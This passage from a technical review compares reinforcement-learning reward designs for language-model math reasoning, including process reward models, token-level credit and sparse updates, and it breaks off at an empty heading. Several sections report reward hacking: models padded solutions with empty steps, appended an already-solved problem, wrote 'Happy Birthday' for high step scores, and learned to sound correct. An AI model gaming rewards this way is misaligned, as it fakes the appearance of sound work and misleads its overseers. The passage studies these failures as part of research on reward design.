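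Other obvious remedies work less well. Gao and colleagues found that with a fixed penalty per step, or with division by length, some repetitive solutions could still score higher than correct ones. Averaging the step scores has a similar weakness. If two sound steps score 0.9 and a faulty one scores 0.1, the average is 0.63, but seven more empty steps at 0.9 raise it to 0.82. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models inflated their step counts when the step average made up 40% of the reward. Another reward design led them to collapse each solution into a single step. When the reward included no format rules, a model failed the assigned problem but earned full marks by appending a different problem that was already solved.

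### PURE: the lowest score instead of the sum

When developers use a process reward model to choose between finished answers, they often judge each answer by its lowest step score. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking and propose PURE, which uses the minimum in training too. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a response of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

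$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The steps leading up to the worst step share its score, and steps after it get nothing. The minimums for the three rows of the last table are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2, so padding does not raise the score, and a response with a faulty step gets that step's score. The minimum also gives a low score to Emadi's 100-step chain with one fatal error, which earns 99% of the maximum under a sum.

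In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that leaves the rest of the training code unchanged. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/T)}\, r_i$$

With a small temperature $T$, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score.

The paper includes a failed nine-step response to a problem about rotating a complex number. Its process reward model scored the first four steps between 0.75 and 0.99 and four of the last five below zero. A plain sum of the scores gives the first step a credit of +2.54 and the fifth, which contains the first error, −1.07. The opening steps mostly describe a plan, so this credit trains the model to plan without solving anything. With the weighted scores at $T = 1$, every step gets negative credit, from −0.05 for the last to −0.32 for the fifth.

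The experiments used a process reward model trained on PRM800K and a critic-free algorithm, RLOO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checks on every problem | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, with answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

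On the Qwen2.5-Math models, runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates as runs with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. When Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the minimum with a plain sum, training collapsed at update 25, and adding answer checks did not prevent the collapse.

Most of the five-point lead in the middle column comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is only 0.6 points. The gains for the other two models are spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

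Reported scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect what happened later in training. With step scores alone, the minimum only delayed the hacking. At update 270, rewards rose while accuracy fell sharply, as happened in every run of this kind. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model that reads from left to right scores each step without access to later text, so it can give such an opening a high score even when no solution follows. Answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 problems were enough to prevent this.

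Answer checks have weaknesses too. In a run with doubled step scores, some very repetitive responses still ended in the right answer and received full reward. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses first appeared.

### Reward Granularity: partial credit on a small model

Three comparisons from 2026 report larger gains from step-level information. The baseline in all three is GRPO, which gives every token in a response equal credit, so the comparisons don't show whether step scores would improve on PPO with a good critic.

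Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of a response's steps that match the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for very long responses. They mixed it with an ordinary answer check in different proportions. The last column shows how many of 45 responses had a logically well-formed chain of reasoning.

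| Weight on the process reward | Accuracy (%) | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13 | 56% |
| 0 (answer check only) | 53.75 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.30 | – |
| 0.5 | 57.40 | – |
| 0.9 | 61.10 | 60% |
| 1 (process reward only) | 63.73 | 22% |

The process reward beat the answer check by almost ten points. Despite the paper's title, both rewards assigned credit to the whole response, because the share of matching steps is a single number that GRPO applies to every token. The gain must come from the extra information in the reference solutions, as with the partial credit that Fu and colleagues gave to whole responses.

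The last column contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that process rewards led to more valid steps. Only 10 of the 45 responses were well formed with the process reward alone, compared with 18 with the answer check alone. Chance could explain that difference, but not the difference between 10 and the 27 for the mixture with a weight of 0.9. The process reward alone also produced the longest chains. A small weight on the answer check therefore seems to have kept more responses well formed, though it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

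### Save the Good Prefix: penalties from the first error on

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, avoid interpreting raw scores by using a process reward model only to locate the first error. Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error and the correct steps before it as the "good prefix".

Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong responses and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, with the correct prefix averaging 34% of the steps. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 ordinary attempts failed, but continuing from a correct prefix led to a right answer at least once. That result is hard to interpret because each prefix received 32 continuations, so a problem could get up to 1,024 further attempts.

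VPPO gives a right response a reward of 1 and the good prefix of a wrong response a reward of 0.5, then subtracts the group's average. Suppose one response in four is right, and the rewarded prefix covers 20% of the tokens in each wrong one. Each wrong response averages 0.1 per token, and the group averages 0.325. The right response gets +0.675 per token, the good prefixes get +0.175 and the remaining text gets −0.325. If every response were wrong, GRPO would provide no training signal, while VPPO would still favour the good prefixes over the text after them.

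In an easy group, the average exceeds 0.5, so this calculation would also penalize the good prefixes. Liu and colleagues therefore set negative prefix values to zero for a model that was already instruction-tuned.

VPPO had its own padding problem. The code recognized steps by the literal labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the policy learned to split its work into many tiny steps so that more text came before the first error and earned a reward. To remove this incentive, Liu and colleagues ended the rewarded text earlier, by as many tokens as the question contained, so the penalty begins slightly before the first error.

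The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Two other methods in the comparison also use a model's judgments of the steps but convert them into a single score for the response.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Average step score mixed with the answer check | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| One score based on the share of steps before the first error | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
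| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO and took about 1.1 times as long per update. The method in the third row uses similar information to VPPO but applies it to the whole response, and did worse than GRPO on two of the three models. This suggests that where the signal is applied matters, although the two methods also use different reward formulas and normalization.

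### P2T: from step scores to token rewards

A process reward model gives one score to a whole step, which can contain hundreds of tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes Process-to-Token (P2T), which divides that score among the step's tokens without training another model.

The idea is to replace a token with a meaningless one and see how much the step's score $R_s$ changes. Doing this for every token would require a separate run of the reward model each time, so P2T estimates all the changes at once from a gradient:

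$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R_s \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ inside the reward model, and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for a padding token. The token's reward is

$$r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\, w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

where $\eta = 0.5$ and the sum covers the tokens in the step. P2T adds $r_i$ to the token's ordinary GRPO advantage. Later steps do not affect a token's reward, so padding a solution does not increase the credit for its earlier steps.

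These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with P2T | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.0 | 53.8 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.4 | 35.8 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.4 | 57.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with extended thinking | 66.7 | 69.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, without it | 47.8 | 53.0 | 5.2 |

The gains were largest on competition problems, averaging 4.0 to 12.2 points on two years of AIME and AMC 2023, compared with 0.6 to 5.8 points on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues attribute this to longer solutions, in which one faulty step can make the answer wrong.

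Part of the gain may come from problems where all eight responses are right, since GRPO makes no update on them. This would often have happened, because the DeepSeek model already solved 83.9% of MATH-500 before this training, which used problems from the same dataset. P2T's rewards still provide a signal on these problems because they do not depend on differences within the group.

An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separates the effect of step scores from that of token rewards. Accuracy was 48.0 with outcome rewards, 50.6 when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8 with the full method. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute 3.2 points of the 5.8-point gain to the division among tokens.

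That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in the rewards. Suppose a 50-token step scores −0.6. A token with 20% of the total influence gets −0.66, and one with 1% gets −0.603. Over the whole step, the division changes the total reward by only 1%. The strength of the division, $\eta$, also made little difference. Scores stayed between 53.2 and 53.8 as $\eta$ ranged from 0.25 to 1, so most of the improvement was already present at 0.25. Repeated runs would show how much of the improvement is variation between runs.

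Accuracy also depended on the padding token and the reward model. Replacing the padding token with an end-of-turn marker lowered accuracy to 50.3, slightly below the result without division. Three process reward models led to scores of 53.8, 52.4 and 50.0, a 3.8-point spread that is about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO.

### Other comparisons, and the cost of sampling

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), whose main proposal concerns prompts rather than rewards, also supports using step scores. It compares GRPO with four process-reward methods, including PRIME, at two model sizes. The process rewards did better than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons on language tasks and in all eight on tasks that combine images and text, but they made little difference on video.

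The strongest negative result concerns step scores computed directly from continuations sampled during training. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each response at five points and sampled four continuations from each. These continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 1.5 points higher with step rewards than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 7.8 points lower after the same training time and 14.3 points lower after the same number of generated tokens.

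A version closer to VinePPO did better but still scored 1.1 points below GRPO with the same training time. VinePPO had outperformed PPO with equal training time in its original experiments, which used nine continuations at every step and models fine-tuned for the task.

A trained process reward model avoids this sampling during reinforcement learning, as VPPO's modest overhead shows, but training it still requires labels. Singh and colleagues also found that doubling GRPO's learning rate raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy by 1.9 points. That equals VPPO's largest average gain, so modest improvements over GRPO are weak evidence for a method unless the baseline was carefully tuned.

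### Can step scores correct an unseen flaw?

Step scores are attractive mainly because they can reflect a faulty step even when the final answer is right. Whether they do depends on the labels and on how the algorithm uses the scores.

VPPO cannot correct faulty steps in a response that reaches the right answer, because it looks for errors only in responses with wrong answers. When the answer is right, every step receives full reward, including the faulty ones.

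P2T can make training favour a valid step over a mistake that leads to the right answer more often, if its reward model scores validity accurately. In the two-step example, after a bad first step, a second mistake leads to a right answer a fifth of the time, while a good second step never does. With a success rate of 0.3, GRPO's average advantage is about −0.22 for the second mistake and −0.65 for the good step, so it favours the mistake. If the reward model gives the mistake −0.6 and the good step +0.6, the totals become −0.82 for the mistake and −0.05 for the good step, ignoring P2T's small adjustment within steps. Training then favours the good step. A reward model trained on continuations would tend to score the mistake higher than the good step.

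When step scores are added, the policy may learn to satisfy the reward model instead of reasoning well. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts answer checks, which are reliable but sparse, with process reward models, which may be biased, poorly calibrated and open to hacking. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores may reward "fluent but incorrect" solutions. Its method, PROGRS, compares step scores only among responses with the same outcome, so that a wrong answer cannot gain merely from sounding good.

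The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related warning that a policy rewarded for plausible steps may "learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". The padded solutions in Gao and colleagues' experiments are a crude example of this and easy to notice. A persuasive but invalid argument would be harder to detect, especially if the same kind of model produced the training labels and evaluated the results.

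Most of these experiments measured only final answers, so they cannot show whether step scores made the reasoning more valid. Palandye and colleagues also checked the reasoning. Their process reward, used alone, produced the highest accuracy but the fewest well-formed chains.

### Error finders trained only on outcomes

Outcome rewards can also train a model to find errors. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a problem and a proposed solution, then writes its thinking, a label for each step and a verdict on the whole solution. Training uses GRPO with a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. No reward depends directly on the step labels.

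The method, called TIPS, used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. The table compares it on ProcessBench with other ways of training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Log-ratio model, 3,200 outcome labels | 26.7 |
| Log-ratio model, 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| Continuation labels, with noise removed | 61.7 |
| TIPS, 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |

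A version of the model designed for extended thinking improved more, from 60.3 to 85.2. It scored higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4), a much larger model, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9).

The written thinking appears to be essential. Training improved the model's score by 13.9 points when it thought before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't. Checking the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, so a reward for the verdict also reinforces careful checking. The model therefore learned to judge individual steps even though every token received the same score.

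This training does not always work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting whether a solution was wrong, but its ability to locate the error peaked early and then declined, probably because it found a way to make the prediction without locating the error. On tasks for tool-using agents, the thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, because a failed task often has no clearly invalid step.

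Better error finding also barely improved the thinking model's ability to choose answers. Its accuracy when picking the best of eight solutions was 72.8% before training and 73.3% afterwards. These experiments did not use the error finder as a reward for training another model, which would give that model an incentive to exploit the error finder's mistakes. Solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step are also difficult for this training, because it rewards the verdict "correct" for them.

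## How many tokens need a training signal

RLMEC argues that a whole-response reward puts most of its signal on tokens that make no difference, and VinePPO found that most steps barely change the chance of success. If RLMEC is right, training should work about as well when it skips most tokens. Since 2025, several groups have tried this, in some cases keeping only one token per response.

Their results bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a few tokens decide whether a response succeeds, that a signal on a few tokens is enough to train a model, and that training needs labels for which tokens are right or wrong. Token-level rewards rely on the third claim, which does not follow from the other two.

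### Reinforcement learning changes few tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. The original model solved MATH-500 problems, always writing its most likely token. At each position, they checked whether the trained model would have chosen a different one. They also measured the original model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy:

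$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens.

| Model and algorithm | Positions with a new choice | Average rank of the new choice in the original model | Entropy compared with unchanged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 2.30 | 7.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 2.14 | 8.3 times |
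| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 2.39 | 9.4 times |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 2.25 | 12.6 times |

The paper's summary gives the range as 1–3% of positions, although the PPO model changed the choice at nearly 4%. These figures include only positions where the new choice was among the original model's top five. Choices from outside the top five occurred at no more than 0.12% of positions.

Akgül and colleagues then let the original model write, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level. This result was guaranteed, although they treat it as evidence of cause. Neither model chose tokens at random, so using the trained model's token at every disagreement reproduces the trained model's own output.

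A second, more informative version used the trained model's choice only where the original model's entropy was above 1.2, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model for the 7B GRPO pair, came close for the PPO pair, and clearly beat the original model for the other two pairs. Substituting random tokens from the original model's top 20 did not help.

In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between a model and its RL-trained version at positions where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold. Their main model was Qwen2.5-32B. Inserting about 280 tokens per response (7.8%) from the DAPO-trained version raised the original model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 44%, roughly the trained model's level. Inserting about 173 tokens (10%) from the original model lowered the trained model's accuracy to about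 8%. For a GRPO-trained version, which scored only about 25%, it took 38 tokens to raise the original model to the trained model's level and 29 to bring the trained model back down.

These swaps support the claim that a few tokens decide the outcome, but not that those tokens are right or wrong in themselves. Where the original model's tokens made a solution fail, they were mostly plausible, and some would look interchangeable with the trained model's to a human reader. Someone labelling each token for correctness would have marked both models' tokens as correct.

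The swaps also do not show that training needs a signal only at these positions. The models had trained on every token, and the probabilities of near-certain tokens barely change whatever their reward.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim directly. They trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO but applied the training signal only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Those tokens still received the ordinary whole-response score. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

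| Tokens in the update | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.7 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
| 20% with the highest entropy | 54.2 | 64.4 | 70.7 |

Dropping 80% of the tokens from the training signal did not hurt the smallest model's performance and improved that of the larger two. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, where the 32B model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training the 8B model on only the dropped tokens worked much worse than training it on all of them.

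The gains may have a cause other than more accurate credit assignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method improves exploration, since the models stayed more uncertain during training and so tried more varied solutions. The responses also became longer, by 24% for the 32B model and 61% for the 14B model, which gave the models more tokens to reason with.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from confident tokens. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, show that

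$$I(a_t;\, R \mid s_t) \leq H_t$$

The left side is the mutual information between the next token and the final reward, which measures how much the choice of token reveals about the reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, a standard inequality implies that the root-mean-square advantage over the possible tokens is at most $\sqrt{H_t/2}$. Wang and colleagues found that about half of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's responses had entropy below 0.01, so the root-mean-square advantage at those positions is at most about 0.07.

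He, Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on separate groups of tokens. Training on low-entropy tokens from correct responses took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy ones to reach the same average accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

But entropy only limits how much a position can matter. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where entropy is high but the choice makes no difference. Selecting by entropy would also skip some tokens that matter. If a model makes an arithmetic slip at some position once in a thousand times, the entropy there is only about 0.008, but the slip may cut the chance of success by 0.6. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) similarly criticizes most selection rules for using a single signal instead of combining the model's uncertainty with the probability of the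 token it actually wrote.

### Random tokens as a control

*Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares training on uncertain, or high-entropy, tokens with training on an equal number of random ones, over three training runs. Wang and colleagues' main experiments did not include this comparison. On text-only reasoning, high-entropy tokens consistently beat random ones, and training on the top 10% or 20% beat training on all tokens. On tasks that combine images and text, high-entropy tokens did about as well as random ones and did not consistently beat training on all tokens.

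Random selection can work well on its own. In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a random half of the tokens. The accuracies below are averages over five runs.

| Tokens in the update | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.8 | 25.7 | 20.2 |
| A random half | 76.8 | 24.5 | 20.7 |
| The first half of each response | 63.3 | 19.0 | 15.9 |

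Training on a random half of the tokens works because the half is a fair sample. If each token enters the update with probability $p$ and the algorithm multiplies its contribution by $1/p$, the average update is the same as with all tokens. Always keeping the first half does not guarantee this, because later tokens never enter the update.

Training on a smaller random share of tokens makes the updates noisier. The average squared size of a token's contribution grows by a factor of $1/p$, which is 2 for half the tokens and 3,000 for one token in 3,000. Sang and colleagues found that training became unstable once $p$ was so low that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, dominated. An older model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also scored lower on the 2024 AIME when trained on a random half of the tokens (19.0%) than on all of them (25.9%), though its runs varied widely.

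### One or two tokens in distillation

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, went much further. Most of their experiments use on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores each token of it. The reward is

$$r_t = \log \pi_\text{teacher}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\text{student}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

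so a token earns a positive reward if the teacher finds it more likely than the student does. No program checks the answer. Liu and colleagues kept only one or two tokens per response, about 0.05% of the total, and excluded the rest from the update.

They tested nine student-teacher pairs from the Qwen3 family. The table shows three of these, with average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT.

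| Tokens in the update | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 4B base student, 4B teacher | 8B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 8.7 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| All | 27.5 | 16.1 | 47.5 |
| One at random | 15.6 | 10.8 | 29.9 |
| The one with the lowest reward | 26.8 | 14.3 | 42.8 |
| The one with the highest reward | 29.0 | 16.4 | 48.1 |
| Both the lowest and the highest | 28.9 | 15.4 | 49.3 |
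| A random 0.1% | 25.6 | 11.4 | 44.4 |

Liu and colleagues say that in every pair, at least one sparse version matched or beat full training. That comparison favors sparse training because it picks the best of six versions after seeing the scores. It is fairer to choose one rule in advance. Training on only the lowest- and highest-reward tokens beat full training in six pairs, tied in one and lost in two. Most of the leads were under two points, which could be chance with eight attempts at each of 90 problems, so it is safer to conclude that this version did about as well as full training.

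Training on just one random token per response helped in all nine pairs, producing between 37% and 94% of the improvement from full training. This is plausible because each gradient step still used 64 tokens, one from each of 64 responses, and one pass through the training problems used about 17,000. The optimizer also rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a loss with far fewer terms can still change the model substantially.

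In the last pair, training on the highest-reward token moved the student further from the teacher than it had been at the start, yet the student became slightly more accurate than the teacher (48.1 against 46.8), so the sparse versions were not simply imitating the teacher more efficiently. Response length may also have contributed. In the five pairs whose students had already been through post-training, the two-token rule always beat full training, and the correct responses were 11% to 42% longer.

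Liu and colleagues also read the tokens that the two-token rule had selected early in one run. The lowest-reward tokens were mostly correct ones that the teacher would have written differently, such as notation or a line break. Only a small fraction were real errors, such as giving 272 as the least common multiple of 15 and 16. This is evidence against the third claim, at least when the goal is right answers, because the student improved greatly from penalties that fell mostly on correct tokens.

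### The same test in PPO

Liu and colleagues ran a single PPO experiment, training Qwen3-4B-Base on 17,398 mathematics problems. They sampled eight responses per problem and checked the final answers with a program. They used a critic, set $\lambda = 1$ and left out the KL penalty. They selected tokens by the same rules as before, with PPO's advantage in place of the teacher's reward. The baseline was PPO on every token.

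With version 0.8.0 of verl, a reinforcement learning library, the baseline of PPO on every token failed to improve the model. Several sparse versions succeeded, including those that trained on only one random token, the lowest-advantage token or the highest-advantage token. With a development version of verl 0.9.0 and the same settings, both the baseline and the sparse versions worked well. The paper's claim that sparse PPO helps "even in settings where dense supervision fails" therefore depends on the older software, and may reflect a fault in it.

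Liu and colleagues report the PPO results only as curves of pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, for $k$ up to 128. With the newer software and many attempts, the sparse versions matched or beat full PPO on the 2024 AIME but fell short on the 2025 AIME. Overall, they produced right answers less efficiently than full PPO. The PPO results therefore support only the claim that one token per response is enough for some learning, which is weaker than the claim the distillation results support.

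Liu and colleagues report that GRPO and REINFORCE did not improve the model with such sparse updates in preliminary experiments, but they give no settings or scores. They chose PPO because it gives each token its own advantage.

Giving each token its own advantage could help in choosing the token. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the token with the lowest advantage in a failed response is the one written when the critic's prediction was highest. With an accurate critic, this is often where the solution starts to go wrong. In the tank problem from the earlier VinePPO example, choosing the token with the lowest advantage would select the faulty division. GRPO cannot select a token this way because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

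This does not explain why one random token worked in PPO, since random selection ignores the differences between advantages. One possible reason is that PPO, unlike GRPO, can still learn from problems where every response is right or every one is wrong. Another is the learning rate, which was ten times higher in the PPO runs than in Liu and colleagues' ordinary GRPO runs. Sang and colleagues' analysis suggests that noise may also contribute. GRPO runs with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tokens would show where learning stops.

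Liu and colleagues suggest that noise is one reason sparse PPO did worse than sparse distillation. PPO estimates each token's advantage from the final answer, whereas in distillation a teacher model scores the token directly.

### What random selection means for precise credit

Training on one random token per response helps because, across thousands of responses, the random positions include decisive tokens along with unimportant ones, and the average update points in roughly the same direction as an update on every token. Whole-response rewards rely on the same kind of averaging. An algorithm can therefore learn without identifying which token decided a particular response.

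Assigning credit precisely can still make learning more efficient. Training with the two-token rule beat training on one random token in all nine distillation pairs, and training on high-entropy tokens beat training on random ones on text. Many tokens add computation but little learning, so the complaint about wasted signal is fair in this limited sense.

Distillation on randomly selected tokens also keeps the reward precise, because each selected token still receives the teacher's score for that specific token. A direct test of whether this precision matters would keep the same positions and shuffle the rewards among the tokens of each response. If the student learned just as well, the token-specific part of the reward would not matter.

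## Whether outcome rewards reinforce faulty reasoning behind correct answers

Nearly every experiment described so far measured success by final answers, which can't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. To learn whether outcome rewards reinforce faulty reasoning, researchers have to check the steps in solutions that reached the right answer. A few groups have done this, and the share of correct answers they found to rest on faulty reasoning ranges from almost none to half.

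### Grade-school problems

Human graders carried out an early check of this kind for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. One version imitated the dataset's human-written solutions, so every step was supervised. Another learned from final answers by generating 96 solutions to each problem and training on those that ended in the right answer, for up to five rounds. This method, called expert iteration, is simpler than PPO and never penalizes a failed response.

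The graders then read solutions with right answers to 200 problems per model.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |

The lower figure in brackets counts a solution as faulty only if both graders found an error, and the higher figure counts it if either did. The graders evidently disagreed a lot.

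One of the faulty solutions is to a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out six a day and 12 in total, but it justified the last step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

The first two versions were about equally accurate, but the second, which learned from final answers, had faulty reasoning behind nearly twice as many of its right answers. The reward may not be the cause, because the first version had thousands of sound human solutions to imitate, while the second had only five worked examples and its own writing. The third row is a better test because it shows the first version after further training on final answers. The share of its right answers with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a statistically significant change.

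Uesato and colleagues also found that whole-response labels can teach a model to check steps. They trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human labels for the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. When they used it to choose among the first version's solutions, the faulty share fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. They say this happens because recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in domains other than mathematics, where wrong steps more often lead to a good outcome.

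### Olympiad problems

Faulty reasoning behind correct answers is much more common on hard problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. The table covers the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof.

| Source | Problems | Right answer | Sound reasoning | Sound share of right answers |
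|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 88.1% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning (forum problems) | 56 | 92.9% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 39.7% | 49.6% |

The graders were mathematics graduate students with competition experience. They had the official solutions, and three of them reviewed each label in turn. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. The graders flagged errors in calculation and logic, circular arguments, and guesses, such as assuming that a pattern seen in a few examples always holds. This standard is similar to a competition jury's and stricter than checking whether any statement is false, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for GSM8K.

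Guo and colleagues graded the models only after training, so their data cannot support their interpretation of the gap between 80.1% and 39.7% as a sign of reward hacking. Training would have improved the reasoning if 30% of right answers had been soundly reasoned before reinforcement learning, but damaged it if 70% had been.

They also report that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions they sampled contain flaws, and warn that such data could pass flawed reasoning on to other models. But in their results, 57.7% is the share of correct answers from that source that have *sound* reasoning. They probably reversed the figure, in which case the flawed share is 42.3%.

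### An argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning even though they never measure it. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a response with sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that a response with faulty reasoning does. If a share $p$ of responses to a problem is sound, the average reward is

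$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean GRPO advantages are therefore

$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{(sound)} \qquad \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{(faulty)}$$

When $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the average advantage is positive for sound responses and negative for faulty ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound reasoning steadily more common.

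Suppose 20% of responses are sound, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

| Response | Share of all responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 18% | +1.18 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 2% | −0.85 |
| Faulty, right answer | 24% | +1.18 |
| Faulty, wrong answer | 56% | −0.85 |

The mean advantage is +0.97 for sound responses and −0.24 for faulty ones, as the theorem predicts. However, 57% of rewarded responses (24 of every 42) are faulty, and each gets the same advantage as a sound response with the right answer.

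This limits how much training on a single problem can improve reasoning. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every rewarded response by the same factor. Wrong answers gradually disappear, and the share of responses with sound reasoning rises from 20% to 43% (18 out of 42), where it stops because only right answers are left. Throughout, 57% of right answers come from faulty reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training, but in this simple model it rises to 1, because the only faulty responses left are those with right answers.

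Training can reduce the share of right answers reached by faulty reasoning only if what the model learns on one problem changes how it answers others. A bad habit that leads to the right answer on one problem may fail on ten others, and the penalties on those ten can make the habit rarer everywhere. Real models do generalize in this way to some extent, but the theorem does not cover this generalization, so only measurements can show how much it helps.

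### When faulty reasoning keeps its reward

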